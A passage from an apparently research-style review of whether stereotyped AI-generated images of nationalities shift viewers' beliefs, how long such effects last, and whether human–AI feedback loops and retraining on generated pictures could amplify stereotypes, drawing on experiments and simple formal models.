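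The influencers' videos made participants more favourable towards China and improved their views of its culture, economy and political system. Each extra minute watched raised favourability by about 0.1 points on a 4-point scale. The researchers used the random assignment to estimate this figure, rather than a simple comparison of long and short viewers, because people who already like China may choose to watch for longer.

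State media had the opposite effect, lowering favourability by about 0.05 per minute. The state videos that lowered it most criticised the United States or showed off Chinese power, while the influencer videos that raised it most showed modern cities, electric cars and infrastructure. Participants had acknowledged beforehand that they might see content from the Chinese government, which may have made them more suspicious of anything that looked official.

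This is good evidence that a few minutes on a phone can change attitudes to a named country, even one that Americans hear about constantly, but it is weaker evidence about AI-generated stereotypes. The videos had speech and arguments, which a picture of a Mexican man in a hat does not. Participants also rated China as a country, and someone can admire a country's trains without changing their opinion of its people. No video affected the one political action that the researchers measured, which was clicking a link to sign a petition condemning the Chinese government.

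Still, the most effective videos suggest which AI-generated images might matter. If seeing modern cities improves people's view of a country, an image generator that shows only its villages could worsen that view, or at least deny the country a benefit that others get.

### Magazine covers and film posters

AlDahoul and colleagues' experiments with magazine covers and film posters used still images, so they are closer in form to AI-generated pictures. Participants saw eight stereotyped images, eight images that were more varied, or no images.

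White-only fashion covers did not significantly change how attractive participants found Black, Asian or Latino people. Diverse covers raised the ratings of Asian people by about 9 points and those of Latino people by about 5, but did not significantly change those of Black people. Ratings of White people rose by about 8 points after either set, although only two of the eight diverse covers showed White models. Two covers with White models had about the same effect as eight, which fits priming better than the idea that people tally the examples they see.

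Film posters affected estimates in both directions. Participants who saw posters with diverse casts estimated that Black and Latino people held about 4 percentage points more of the leadership positions in society than participants who saw no posters estimated. Compared with the same no-poster group, those who saw White-only posters gave estimates that were roughly 3 to 10 points lower for all three minorities and 6 points higher for White people. Unlike in the cover experiment, the stereotyped images did appear to make things worse.

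The last experiment is the closest parallel to the sombrero, because its posters differed in what people wore. Participants who had seen actresses in revealing clothes agreed more strongly, by 0.34 points on a 7-point scale, that women in media are cast for their looks. Posters with actresses in other clothes made no significant difference. But film posters are real evidence of how the film industry presents women, so participants may have drawn a fairly sensible conclusion. An AI-generated picture of a Mexican provides no such evidence about how Mexicans dress.

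The US participants judged groups they might meet every day. The researchers measured only the immediate effect, and no question concerned a foreign nationality.

### Do pictures affect beliefs more than words?

The experiment on Google searches by Guilbeault and colleagues gives a reason to worry about pictures in particular. The image group rated occupations as more strongly gendered than the text group did, by an average of 0.06 on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male). The text group's ratings did not differ significantly from the control group's.

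The difference was much larger for some occupations. The average rating for "model" was −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the image group.

One explanation is that text can leave gender out. "The doctor administered the test" doesn't indicate the doctor's gender, but a photograph of the doctor usually does. The same reasoning applies to nationality. An email about a Mexican customer doesn't need to mention clothes, but a picture of the customer has to show some kind of clothing.

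Guilbeault and colleagues also compared the images with what people already believed, which the audits of nationality did not do. Across almost 3,000 social categories, such as "neighbour" and "banker", Google's images leaned more towards men than a separate panel's opinions did, but by an average of only 0.025 on the same scale from −1 to 1. News text leaned less towards men than the panel's opinions did, by 0.084. On average, then, the images exaggerated public opinion only slightly.

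Pictures are not always more persuasive than text. *The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations* found that an AI-generated video of a foreign-policy scenario changed participants' policy preferences about as much as a long text did, and slightly less than text with images. The Google result may depend on pictures that carry information the text leaves out. When a text already includes the relevant details, a video of them may add little.

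### Stories that reduce prejudice

Television can also improve attitudes to groups that viewers seldom meet. Psychologists call this mediated contact, because viewers get to know members of the group through a screen. *Entertainment-education effectively reduces prejudice* (Murrar and Brauer, 2018) compared a sitcom about diverse, relatable Arab and Muslim characters with one that had an all-White cast. Viewers of the first sitcom scored lower on both implicit and stated prejudice, and still did four weeks later. In a second experiment, a four-minute music video that showed Arabs and Muslims as likeable reduced prejudice more than two established methods did.

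Some studies concern more specific groups. *Improving Intergroup Attitudes through Televised Vicarious Intergroup Contact* (Joyce and Harwood, 2012) found that footage of an illegal immigrant interacting with a US citizen who patrolled the border changed viewers' attitudes to illegal immigrants. *Giving the Underdog a Leg Up* (Bruneau, Lane and Saleem) reports three experiments in which Americans watched a brief video about nonviolent resistance by Palestinians. They had more favourable attitudes to Palestinians than people who watched either an unrelated film trailer or a trailer about sympathetic Palestinians who used violence. The second comparison shows that merely seeing sympathetic Palestinians can't explain the effect.

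These studies show that a short film can change how much people like a national or ethnic group. No experiment has yet tested whether AI-generated images can do the same. Films like these work by presenting members of a group as individuals, whereas stereotyped pictures make them look interchangeable. A picture of a man in a sombrero may therefore not harm attitudes to Mexicans as much as a good sitcom would help them. In the magazine experiment, diverse covers raised the ratings of two minorities, while White-only covers barely changed them.

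### Is nationality easier or harder to influence?

The best reason to expect larger effects for nationality than for gender is that most people know far fewer Kazakhs or Ugandans than women or men. By the counting formula, six pictures should matter more when a viewer can remember only two real examples. Tourism researchers make a similar assumption. *The Role of Stereotypes in the Way Polish Tourists Perceive Romania* treats experts on Romania separately from the general public because people who stereotype a destination usually know little about it.

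Lack of knowledge also makes errors harder to notice. In *Back to the Communities*, people from Switzerland assessed AI-generated images of their country, some of which presented Bavarian lederhosen as Swiss. The only German-speaking Swiss person in the group objected, while the French speakers did not notice. If some Swiss people miss such a mistake, few viewers in distant countries would catch it.

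On the other hand, another picture may add nothing to the most familiar stereotypes of the best-known countries. A generated image is more likely to influence a viewer who had no idea what people wear in Kazakhstan before seeing it.

National stereotypes can also be positive, negative or neutral. A viewer may find a sombrero charming, silly or neither, so learning to expect Mexicans to wear one gives no clear reason to like them more or less. Müller and colleagues point out that news coverage can stereotype ethnic groups as heroes as well as threats. If some viewers come to like a nationality more and others less, the average attitude could stay the same.

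People can also change their minds about part of a nationality without changing them about the rest. *GroupEnvoy (2026)* tested an AI chat agent that speaks for an absent group, in this case Chinese international students. Of 17 participants, including some in a comparison condition, 12 reported that their attitudes to these students had improved or their preconceptions had softened at least partly. Only two reported a change in attitude to Chinese people in general, because participants regarded the students as a separate group. Similarly, someone who sees a picture of a man in a sombrero could regard him as a festival performer rather than a typical Mexican.

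Findings about one group may also not apply to another. *Reducing implicit racial preferences* (Lai et al., 2014) compared 17 ways to reduce implicit bias and found that eight reduced the implicit preference for White over Black people. Those eight had only weak effects on implicit preferences involving Asian and Hispanic people. If results carry over poorly between racial groups within one country, results about American women or Black Americans are an uncertain guide to attitudes about Mexicans or Finns.

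The arguments for an effect are strongest when viewers estimate how common something is in a little-known country, because they have few other examples and the question asks about what the picture shows. The effect on how much viewers like a country is much harder to predict, including whether it would be positive or negative. The videos about China show that such attitudes can change, but they gave viewers reasons to admire the country.

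### How long do the effects last?

For stereotyped still images, the best evidence of a lasting effect covers three days. Guilbeault and colleagues gave participants the IAT again three days after the Google searches, and only those who had searched for images still showed significantly stronger implicit bias than the control group. This doesn't show that images had a more lasting effect than text, because the comparison was with the control group and not between the image and text groups. The researchers also consider the IAT less reliable than participants' stated ratings.

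Larger studies suggest that most changes in implicit bias disappear quickly. In a follow-up to the contest, Lai, Skinner and colleagues (2016) tested nine procedures on 6,321 participants. In one, people saw pictures of admired Black people, such as Oprah Winfrey, and notorious White people, such as Adolf Hitler, and practised pairing Black faces with good words. In another, people read a vivid story in which a White man attacks them and a Black man rescues them.

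All nine procedures reduced implicit preferences for White people immediately, but none was still effective several hours to several days later. Participants' stated preferences did not change. Scores fell even after the one sham procedure, which was meant as a comparison, so a lower score straight after a procedure doesn't prove that anyone's associations have changed.

Few other researchers have checked whether changes in implicit associations last. Lai and colleagues cite an early version of the meta-analysis by Forscher and colleagues, in which only 22 of 585 studies measured implicit associations beyond a single session. Nine of those found a lasting change, seven did not, and six had mixed results.

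Longer-lasting effects seem to require more than a few pictures. The sitcom about Arab and Muslim characters reduced prejudice for at least four weeks. *Developing scientifically validated bias and diversity trainings that work* describes a programme that teaches people to treat prejudice as a habit they can break. In its first trial, researchers randomly assigned 91 students to the training or a control group. IAT scores fell significantly only among those who took the training, and the reduction lasted until the study ended eight weeks later, a result the article calls unprecedented. Larger trials later replicated the programme's effect on people's awareness of bias and concern about it.

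Almost all of this research tried to reduce bias, so the results may not apply to images that increase it. After a student reads about a Black rescuer, everyday experience may restore the old association to its usual strength. The effect of seeing a sombrero in an image could fade more slowly, because viewers will keep seeing sombreros elsewhere. But it could also fade just as quickly, because the usual strength of the association already reflects that repeated exposure.

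Changes in frequency estimates may also last longer than changes in implicit scores. The people who read about violent carjackings overestimated the danger more a week later than immediately afterward. By then they may have forgotten the statistics but remembered the two victims. No one seems to have repeated the beard questions after a delay.

Persistence matters a great deal if people see such pictures regularly. In a simple model, each exposure raises an estimate by a percentage points, and a share r of any earlier rise is left by the time of the next exposure. After many exposures, the total rise levels off at:

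$$\text{total rise} = \frac{a}{1-r}$$

Suppose a viewer sees one picture a week, and each raises the estimate by 2 points. If a tenth of the rise survives each week, the total levels off at about 2.2 points. If half survives, it levels off at 4 points, and if nine-tenths survives, at 20. This calculation assumes that every picture has the same effect. Later pictures probably have less effect than earlier ones, so the larger figures are probably too high. Still, an effect that looks trivial in one session could matter if enough of it lasts, and researchers can't tell from a single session whether it does.

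### How people see pictures of their own country

People of the nationality portrayed have more to compare the pictures with than outsiders do. For *Back to the Communities*, researchers from eight countries had Google's Gemini generate 312 pictures of things such as breakfasts, birthday parties and people in their own countries. They then assessed the pictures with two or three other people from the same country. They found stereotypes in nearly three-quarters of the pictures and considered about half of those demeaning.

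Ugandan raters objected to pictures that showed only rural, poor parts of the country, even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital. One said that people who saw these pictures would not want to visit, which could damage tourism and the economy. Swiss raters found every picture stereotyped but none demeaning. They saw an idealised Switzerland that the country itself promotes, partly to attract tourists. The two groups' different reactions probably depend on which stereotypes their country gets and whether its own people had any part in choosing them.

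Raters from the same country often disagreed. The three Nigerian raters considered only 3% of their pictures demeaning as a group, but the one woman, who was also the only one still living in Nigeria, found a portrait demeaning that both men were happy with. Irish raters laughed at family pictures full of alcohol, but those who lived abroad were more troubled by how often Guinness appeared, because it reminded them of slights they had experienced there. Each country had so few raters that a figure such as 60% for Uganda reflects the views of three or four people.

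Some raters recognised where a cliché came from. Mexican raters blamed the Pixar film *Coco* for the colourful Day of the Dead decorations in pictures of ordinary life. South Korean raters thought many of their pictures looked more like television dramas than like South Korea.

According to *Pixels of Prejudice* (Elhosary, 2025), Ghosh and colleagues found in 2024 that exoticised AI images of India harmed Indians' perceptions of themselves and their cultural identity. Establishing this stronger claim would require measuring how people see themselves with and without exposure to the images, not just asking what they think of the pictures.

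*Back to the Communities* collected people's judgements of images and did not measure any change in attitude. The raters can say with authority that a grass-thatched hut misrepresents life in Kampala, but they can only predict whether it would put off a tourist from Norway. The study did not include Norwegian tourists, so it could not test that prediction.

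## What would make a feedback loop strengthen stereotypes, and has one been shown?

The effect of seeing one stereotyped picture a week levels off, as long as next year's pictures are no more stereotyped than this year's. A feedback loop could make each generation of pictures more stereotyped than the last. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) presents such a loop for language models as a fact: biased outputs shape human decisions, the results enter new training data, and biases "compound across generations". But bias can also shrink while a loop continues. The outcome depends on a few quantities, some of which experiments have measured in other settings.

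### A minimal model

The following model is only an illustration, because nobody has measured its quantities for national stereotypes.

Let h be how far the average person's belief departs from the truth. If people think that 21% of Mexicans wear a sombrero on a typical day and the true share is 1%, h is 20 percentage points. A generator that learns from these people's pictures shows a bias of a·h. If a is 1, it copies the belief, and if a is 1.5, it exaggerates the error by half. Viewers then move a fraction w of the way from their belief to the pictures. Meanwhile, other evidence, such as a Mexican colleague or a trip to Monterrey, removes a fraction c of the error. After one turn of the loop, the bias is:

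$$h_{\text{next}} = h + w(ah - h) - ch = h\,[1 + w(a-1) - c]$$

The expression in square brackets is the gain, the factor by which the bias is multiplied in one turn of the loop. It exceeds 1 only when w(a − 1) is greater than c, so the push from the images must be stronger than the correction from everything else.

With a = 1.5 and w = 0.1, the images add 5% to the bias in each turn. The result after ten turns depends on c:

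| Correction per turn | Gain with images | Bias after ten turns | Bias after ten turns without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.02 | 1.03 | 34% higher | 18% lower |
| c = 0.08 | 0.97 | 26% lower | 57% lower |

When c is 0.08, the loop slows the stereotype's decline but does not strengthen the stereotype. A researcher who tracked only opinion surveys would see the stereotype fading and might conclude that the images were harmless, although the stereotype would have faded about twice as much without them.

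Because a depends on how the pictures compare with what people believe, a generator can be badly wrong about a country and still reduce the bias. In the earlier example, where viewers guess that 40% of Iranians wear a turban, a is about 0.7 for Stable Diffusion 2, so its pictures would lower the guess. For Stable Diffusion 3, a is about 1.7. With w at 0.1, its pictures would add about 7% to the bias per turn, and the bias would grow unless c was at least that large.

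A generator may also add a bias of its own that doesn't depend on what people believe. If it always shows 10 points more than people expect, with w = 0.1 and c = 0.08, viewers who start with an accurate belief become more biased each turn, but by less each time, and level off at 12.5 points. So a bias that rises for several turns does not prove that the gain is above 1. In a runaway loop, each increase would be larger than the last.

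The model has no upper limit, although the share of generated Mexicans wearing sombreros cannot exceed 100%. It treats a, w and c as constants and everyone as one average person, and it leaves out the months or years between seeing a picture and the release of a generator trained on what viewers posted afterwards. It also treats the correction as independent of the images. If people look at generated pictures instead of photographs from Mexico, c falls and the gain rises, even if a is only 1. Most importantly, the model assumes that a changed belief automatically changes the pictures people publish.

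### Other ways for a loop to amplify

In the minimal model the exaggeration happens inside the generator, but people can also provide it. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, model a population that gets a share μ of its information from AI and the rest from other people. People magnify an error by a factor α when they repeat and share it, and checking or forgetting removes a share δ. The AI retrains on a mix of its old data and whatever is circulating. Combining their two basic equations, before any filtering of AI content, shows that errors die out if:

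$$(1-\delta)\,[\alpha(1-\mu) + \mu] < 1$$

If sharing doesn't magnify errors (α = 1), this condition always holds, however much of people's information comes from AI. The AI in these equations has no tendency to exaggerate, so any growth in errors has to come from social media or gossip. The condition also doesn't depend on how often developers retrain the AI. More frequent retraining only makes errors grow or shrink faster.

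Another route is to count the same evidence twice. A blogger posts a picture of a Mexican in a sombrero, a generator learns from it, and the blogger later sees a similar generated picture and takes it as independent confirmation. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, formalise this for one AI and its users. Let λ₁ be how much weight the AI gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ how much each user gives to the AI's, where 1 means as much as their own. If there are N − 1 users, the group settles with growing confidence on a false belief when:

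$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough, and with a million, weights just above 0.001 would be. Large populations do not automatically meet this condition, because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, people give less weight to each voice as a group grows. When the condition is met, the group becomes sure of a wrong answer, but that answer could be more or less stereotyped than the original belief.

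Predictive policing is an older example of a system whose decisions determine what data it collects. Police find more crime where a model sends them, so the model sends them back. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved that this loop can keep sending police to the same neighborhoods regardless of the true crime rate. Crimes reported by residents play a role similar to c because they don't depend on where police were sent. In the paper's model, these reports weakened the runaway effect but could not remove it unless the designers also changed how the system used its data.

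A feedback loop can stabilize and still do harm. *Performative Prediction* (2020) gives conditions under which a model repeatedly retrained on data it has influenced reaches a point where further retraining changes nothing, though that point may not be the best available. In the model in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), people's beliefs always converge, but they may converge on the wrong value. An AI in that model that learns mainly from a majority group reinforces the group's excess influence, and the result gets worse as the groups become more separate. If foreigners post most of the pictures captioned "Mexican", an image generator could similarly give those pictures too much influence relative to Mexicans' own pictures of themselves. This is speculative, because the model is about people estimating one unknown number and uses no data on images.

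All of these models show that a runaway loop is possible, and some give an exact threshold for it, but none can show whether image generators have crossed that threshold.

### From 53% to 65% to 61%

The best-known experimental evidence comes from Glickman and Sharot, who ran two experiments before the one with financial managers. In the first, a small bias passed from people to an AI and then to new people.

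Fifty participants each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. The researchers made each face by blending a sad and a happy expression of the same person, so they knew the right answer for each array. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time, about 3 percentage points too often.

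The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new arrays, again evenly split. It classified 65.3% of them as more sad. In the minimal model's terms, a was about 5.

Fifty new people first did the task alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. In each of the next 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the network's and could then change their own. They did so about a third of the time when the network disagreed. Those changes might only reflect deference to the machine, so the important measure is their first answer in each trial, before they saw the network's. That answer was "more sad" 56.3% of the time overall, rising from 50.7% in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last. By the last block, their rate of "more sad" answers had moved about three-quarters of the way from where it started to the network's rate.

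The researchers tested whether people would pass on the bias in the same way by replacing the network with another group of participants, who saw the first group's answers and then judged new arrays. This group answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly more than the first group. People who then worked with these human answers showed no significant change.

In two more versions, the researchers told participants that the AI's answers came from a person, or that a person's answers came from an AI:

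| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Own "more sad" answers | Changed answer after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | Rose from 50.7% to 61.4% | 32.7% |
| AI | Person | Rose from 50.5% to 55.3% | 16.8% |
| People | AI | Rose from 49.0% to 54.6% | 31.8% |
| People | Person | No significant change, 51.5% on average | 11.3% |

People learned more bias from the network's more extreme answers, but they also learned some from ordinary human answers that they thought came from an AI. They may have assumed that software would be better at averaging 12 faces in half a second. Viewers have less reason to think that an image generator is an expert on Mexico, and AlDahoul and colleagues found no significant difference between pictures credited to AI and pictures credited to an artist.

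### Why did the network exaggerate?

Glickman and Sharot suspected that the network exaggerated because the participants' answers were so inconsistent, with only 63% correct. To test this, they trained the network on new sets of labels with the same 3-point tilt. When the labels were otherwise accurate, the tilt in the network's output stayed at 3 points. When the labels were otherwise random, it grew to 50 points, meaning the network classified every array as "more sad".

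When the labels are random, the faces carry no information about them, so the network's best guess for any array is the more common label, even if it is only slightly more common. A 53 to 47 split in the labels then becomes 100 to 0 in the network's guesses. When the labels are accurate, the network can predict them from the faces instead of defaulting to the more common one.

A classifier picks the most likely answer, but an image generator is meant to produce a variety of pictures. If 53% of its training pictures of Mexicans included a hat, a generator that reproduced that mix would draw a hat in 53% of its pictures of Mexicans. It would exaggerate only if something pushed its output towards the typical picture. The early steps of the diffusion models that Dehdashtian and colleagues examined may do this. We therefore can't use an a of 5 for a network that judges faces to estimate a for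 a generator that draws Mexicans.

### Learning from an AI that is simply wrong

In the second experiment, Glickman and Sharot programmed the bias into the software instead of having the AI pick it up from people, as it had in the first. They showed 120 people a cloud of moving dots for one second and asked what percentage moved from left to right. After answering, participants decided how much weight to give an algorithm's estimate before seeing it. One algorithm was always right, one was right on average but erratic, and one was too high by about 25 percentage points on average.

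After 30 trials with each algorithm, participants' own estimates were 2.7 points too high with the biased one, compared with 0.6 points when they had worked alone, a shift of about a twelfth of the way to the algorithm's error. In a follow-up, 50 people worked only with the biased algorithm for five blocks, and the shift reached 5 points, or about a fifth of the way. The experiment with financial managers produced a shift of about a ninth. A w of 0.1 is therefore reasonable for a single session with an AI that has a large bias, although the face experiment produced much higher values.

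Participants said that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the measured influence of the two was equal. People can't easily correct for an influence they don't notice, so this finding suggests that viewers' vigilance adds little to c.

The accurate algorithm reduced the average error in people's own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Learning from AI-generated images could similarly weaken a stereotype if the images were more accurate than viewers' beliefs.

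### Did anyone close the loop?

Glickman and Sharot write that they "reveal a feedback loop" and describe a snowball effect in which small errors become much larger. The face experiment connects three of the four links in sequence. People's judgements became training data, the trained network exaggerated their bias, and new people adopted some of it. Few other studies have followed one bias through so many steps and measured it at each.

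However, the researchers did not train a new network on the answers of the people who had changed, so they did not complete the loop. That step looks easy, since they had already trained a network on human answers once. Answers with a tilt of 6 or 11 points would probably produce a network at least as biased as answers with a tilt of 3.

That prediction is reasonable, but the experiment is still worth running. The network exaggerates less when people's answers are more consistent, and people who have spent 300 trials with the same network might answer more consistently than the first group did. The second network would then exaggerate less. The first turn also can't be extrapolated, because the scale ends at 50 points. The tilt grew by a factor of 3.7, from 3.1 points in the first group to 11.4 in the last block of the later one, and three turns at that rate would bring it to more than 150.

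The first group's tilt fell from 6.7 points in the first block to an average of 1.9 in the rest, with no AI involved. The later group also lost its initial tilt before it used the network, so the network created a new bias in these people instead of enlarging one they still had. If the new tilt faded as quickly once the AI was gone, little of it might be left by the time anyone collected answers for another network. Glickman and Sharot say further research is needed on how long the effect lasts.

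In a related experiment, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified tissue samples with help from an AI that was consistently wrong about one type of sample, then classified more samples without it. People can keep making the AI's mistakes after it is gone, but warning them that it might be wrong reduced this.

Judging sad faces is also very different from forming beliefs about nationalities. Participants had no lifelong beliefs about the average mood of 12 blended faces, as they might about nationalities, and on every trial they received an explicit answer to the question they were judging. Someone who sees a picture on a slide isn't told what share of Mexicans wear a sombrero, and may not be thinking about that question.

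### From unequal countries to image searches, and from image searches to hiring

Vlasceanu and Amodio studied something closer to a social stereotype. Their first two studies tested whether image searches return a larger share of men in countries with more gender inequality. A research assistant connected to the internet through servers in different countries, searched Google Images for "person" in the local language, and counted the men and women in the first 100 results. They measured inequality with the World Economic Forum's index of gaps between women and men in work, education, health and politics. The correlation between inequality and the share of men in the results was about 0.5 in both studies and remained after adjusting for the share of women in each population.

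A correlation between countries doesn't show that inequality causes the skewed results, because countries also differ in which photographs are online, what kinds of websites publish them and how people use the word for "person". It also doesn't show that the results become more male when inequality rises, which a loop would require.

The experiments then tested how image results influence people. In the first experiment, about two-thirds of the image results' effect on hiring choices was statistically attributable to whether participants had come to picture a man or a woman in the trade. That supports the idea that pictures change a mental image, which then changes a decision, but this kind of analysis can't rule out that something else changed both the mental image and the decision.

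A constant w fits these results badly. After seeing equal numbers of women and men, participants chose a woman as the more typical member of the trade 58% of the time, which is more than the 50% in the pictures. After seeing only 10% women, they chose a woman 31% of the time, which was not significantly different from before. If national stereotypes behave the same way, images that contradict a belief would change it much more than images that exaggerate it, and a loop would strengthen a stereotype less easily than the minimal model implies. This conclusion needs caution because, in the follow-up experiment, seeing 90% men did shift participants' answers toward men.

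The two halves also don't match exactly. The participants were American, but the search results for "person" that were about 90% men came from Hungary and Turkey. The researchers applied that percentage to wig-makers and other unfamiliar trades without showing that searches for those trades in Hungary or Turkey would return the same share of men.

### Looking for a loop outside the laboratory

Researchers have also looked for signs of a loop in real use of AI, mostly with text. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and ChatGPT models on a public website. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, especially on morality, politics and religion. If models learn from users and then narrow users' ideas, this variety should start to fall faster whenever a newly trained version arrives. By their main measure, it did so after all three version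 changes for which they had data.

Over the whole period, though, variety on those subjects fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active users, all six analyses pointed to a loss of variety after new versions came out, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. People may also type different things into a chatbot because they are using it for different tasks, even if their beliefs stay the same.

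Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found no statistically detectable AI influence on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. For 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, he checked whether the crowd's forecasts moved towards language models' predictions. They did, but after he accounted for forecasts moving towards the true outcome, the crowd had moved an estimated 2.3% of the way to the models' predictions, with a 95% interval from −2.7% to 7.3%.

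This pull is roughly comparable to w, and even the top of the interval is below the 0.1 in the minimal model. But Metaculus forecasters were far more accurate than the language models and had little reason to defer to them. The later forecasts also came from early 2023, when probably few people were using ChatGPT for forecasting, and Spiro compared them with predictions from newer models that nobody could have consulted then. He calculated that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he estimated.

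There are clearer signs that AI influences how people speak. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024) found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", became more common in spontaneous speech. If transcripts of that speech enter the training data of later models, they could complete a feedback loop, but the study measured only the step from AI to people. People can also pick up a word without changing their opinions.

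When people and AI influence each other over several rounds, the result is not always more extreme. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues in which networks of participants revised stories. AI-only networks lost diversity, while mixed networks of people and AI kept a better balance between creativity and diversity. The paper also cites preliminary evidence from Gaubert and colleagues that opinions in mixed networks end up less polarised. Neither experiment was about stereotypes, but both suggest that people can add enough variety to a feedback loop to counteract some of the AI's effect.

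## Do people's choices and retraining carry stereotypes into later images?

The Oslo trainer probably chose the slide's picture of a man in a sombrero from several that the generator produced. If people tend to choose and publish the most stereotyped picture, and developers train new generators on what people publish, later pictures could become more stereotyped. This could happen without changing anyone's beliefs, since a trainer who finds the sombrero silly may still use the picture if all the others include one.

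### Which pictures do people choose?

In *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*, Gao, Xia and Zhong (2025) had ChatGPT, Midjourney and the design tool Canva create 1,110 images, which leaned towards stereotypes of sex and race. In five preregistered experiments with 2,994 US adults, participants were more likely to choose a stereotyped image when more of the options were stereotyped. Their existing biases also affected what they chose.

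A simple formula separates the two influences. Let q be the share of stereotyped pictures on offer, and let r be how many times as likely a person is to choose a given stereotyped picture as a given other one. Then:

$$\text{share chosen} = \frac{rq}{rq + 1 - q}$$

Suppose 60% of the pictures on offer show a sombrero. If people have no preference (r = 1), 60% of the pictures they choose will show one. If they are twice as likely to pick a picture with a sombrero as one without, the share rises to 75%, and if they are half as likely, it falls to 43%.

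Users' preferences matter much less when nearly all the options are the same. Midjourney offers four pictures at a time. If each had a 99% chance of showing a hat, as in Rest of World's count, all four would show one about 96% of the time. A user who wanted a picture without a hat would then have to reword the prompt.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether being aware of the stereotypes changes people's choices. It could lead participants to correct their choices if a stereotype seemed harmful, but made no difference if it seemed harmless. The experiments did not cover nationality, but most people would probably consider clichés like sombreros and fondue harmless. A warning might therefore make people avoid pictures that show all Ugandans as poor, while they keep choosing the clichés.

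The interviews for *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* give a rough estimate of r. The 17 participants made 153 comparisons between a set of pictures from an original prompt and a set from a version that the language model GPT-4o had rewritten to avoid stereotypes. They preferred the less stereotyped set 47% of the time and the original 43%, and were undecided the rest of the time. That gives an r of about 0.9, which would lower the 60% in the example only to 58%, so people who choose like this would pass on the generator's stereotypes almost unchanged. However, many of the prompts were about jobs or adjectives such as "beautiful", so r could be quite different for nationalities.

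The participants' comments help explain the even split. One participant, who knew little about how Bangladeshis look and was thinking of Indian friends, expected a Bangladeshi person to have dark skin and facial hair and would probably accept a picture that showed both. The same participant was disappointed that the pictures of "a beautiful person" included no men. Another expected a French person to stand near a small café or the Eiffel Tower.

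People may want different things from image generators in general than from a particular picture they need. Hardly anyone in the survey by Sim and colleagues wanted generators to exaggerate real differences between men and women. In *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making*, participants from the Global South wanted some diversity, but also enough familiar pictures to avoid confusing users. A familiar picture is useful to someone who needs an audience to recognise "Mexico" within a second or two, even if that person dislikes stereotypes.

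### From the generator to the public

A picture on a slide is usually seen only in the meeting, but news sites reach many more viewers and publish pictures with text that a developer can use as captions. According to Elhosary, several news organisations, including *Le Monde*, *L'Équipe* and *Le Parisien*, have adopted image generators. A generator costs less than buying pictures from stock libraries such as Shutterstock, as journalists have long done. It can also illustrate stories when photography is difficult or could endanger someone, such as in a war or a report on survivors of abuse.

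Editors can reject or correct what a generator gives them. Elhosary tested DALL-E 3 on news topics such as poverty and migration, and revised the prompts when the pictures looked biased. For example, after "poor person" produced four pictures of distressed Black men, Elhosary tried "poor Western person". An editor who does the same reduces the stereotyping the public sees. But Elhosary cites preliminary research in which biases often persisted after people refined their prompts, and an editor with a deadline may not try again.

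*Amplification of conventional female gender displays and reinforcement of Asian stereotypes* (2025) looked for racial and gender stereotypes in AI images of women that users had posted in a public Facebook group. Posted images are well suited to studying how stereotypes feed back into later images, because people have already chosen them. To measure the effect of that choice, though, researchers would also need the images that users generated but did not post.

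### How much training data is AI-generated?

Developers collect training pictures and captions from the web, so a generated picture posted with the caption "Mexican man" can enter a dataset just as a photograph can.

AI-generated text is already widespread on the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four web pages open to automated collection had AI-generated text in August 2026. In a July 2026 snapshot, Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship in over a third of the pages that had appeared since ChatGPT's release. In its 2026 samples, such signs were about ten times as common on .com sites as on .edu or .gov sites.

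Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for images, either on the web or in training datasets. Elite Content Marketer, a marketing site that compiles such statistics, reports that there is no global count of the images people generate with AI. The text figures are a poor substitute because a page with an AI-written article may have real photographs or no pictures.

An overall share would also hide large differences between subjects. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, mention that unrealistic AI-generated pictures came to dominate image search results for baby peacocks. Something similar could happen to a nationality with few photographs online. If the web had 2,000 captioned photographs of Paraguayans, another 2,000 generated pictures would make up half the total, but the same number would be a tiny share of the pictures of Americans, who have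 millions of photographs online.

Developers can try to keep generated pictures out, but each method has weaknesses:

- **Filtering.** People are not much help, since *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) cites studies in which they did only slightly better than guessing. Automatic detectors make mistakes too. A text detector used for *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* flagged many pages from before language models were in common use. An image detector with the same fault would throw away real photographs.
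- **Provenance marks.** C2PA is a technical standard for attaching a record of a file's origin. Elite Content Marketer cites a Reuters Institute figure that fewer than 1% of news images or videos carry one. A company can also put a hidden watermark in its own output, as Google researchers did with machine translations so that they would not train on them later. This does not catch pictures from a rival's generator unless the companies share their methods.
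- **Licensed collections.** These help only if the library that sells the pictures keeps generated ones out or labels them.
- **Older archives.** Pictures from before 2022 include few from modern generators. But a model that learns only from them will keep the stereotypes of that time, and cannot learn from any better photographs that people have published since.

Filters can also distort a dataset by removing rare things. The filter for CC3M, a set of about three million captioned pictures, removed things that appeared fewer than 100 times, which may have excluded minority groups.

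### What happened when researchers retrained models?

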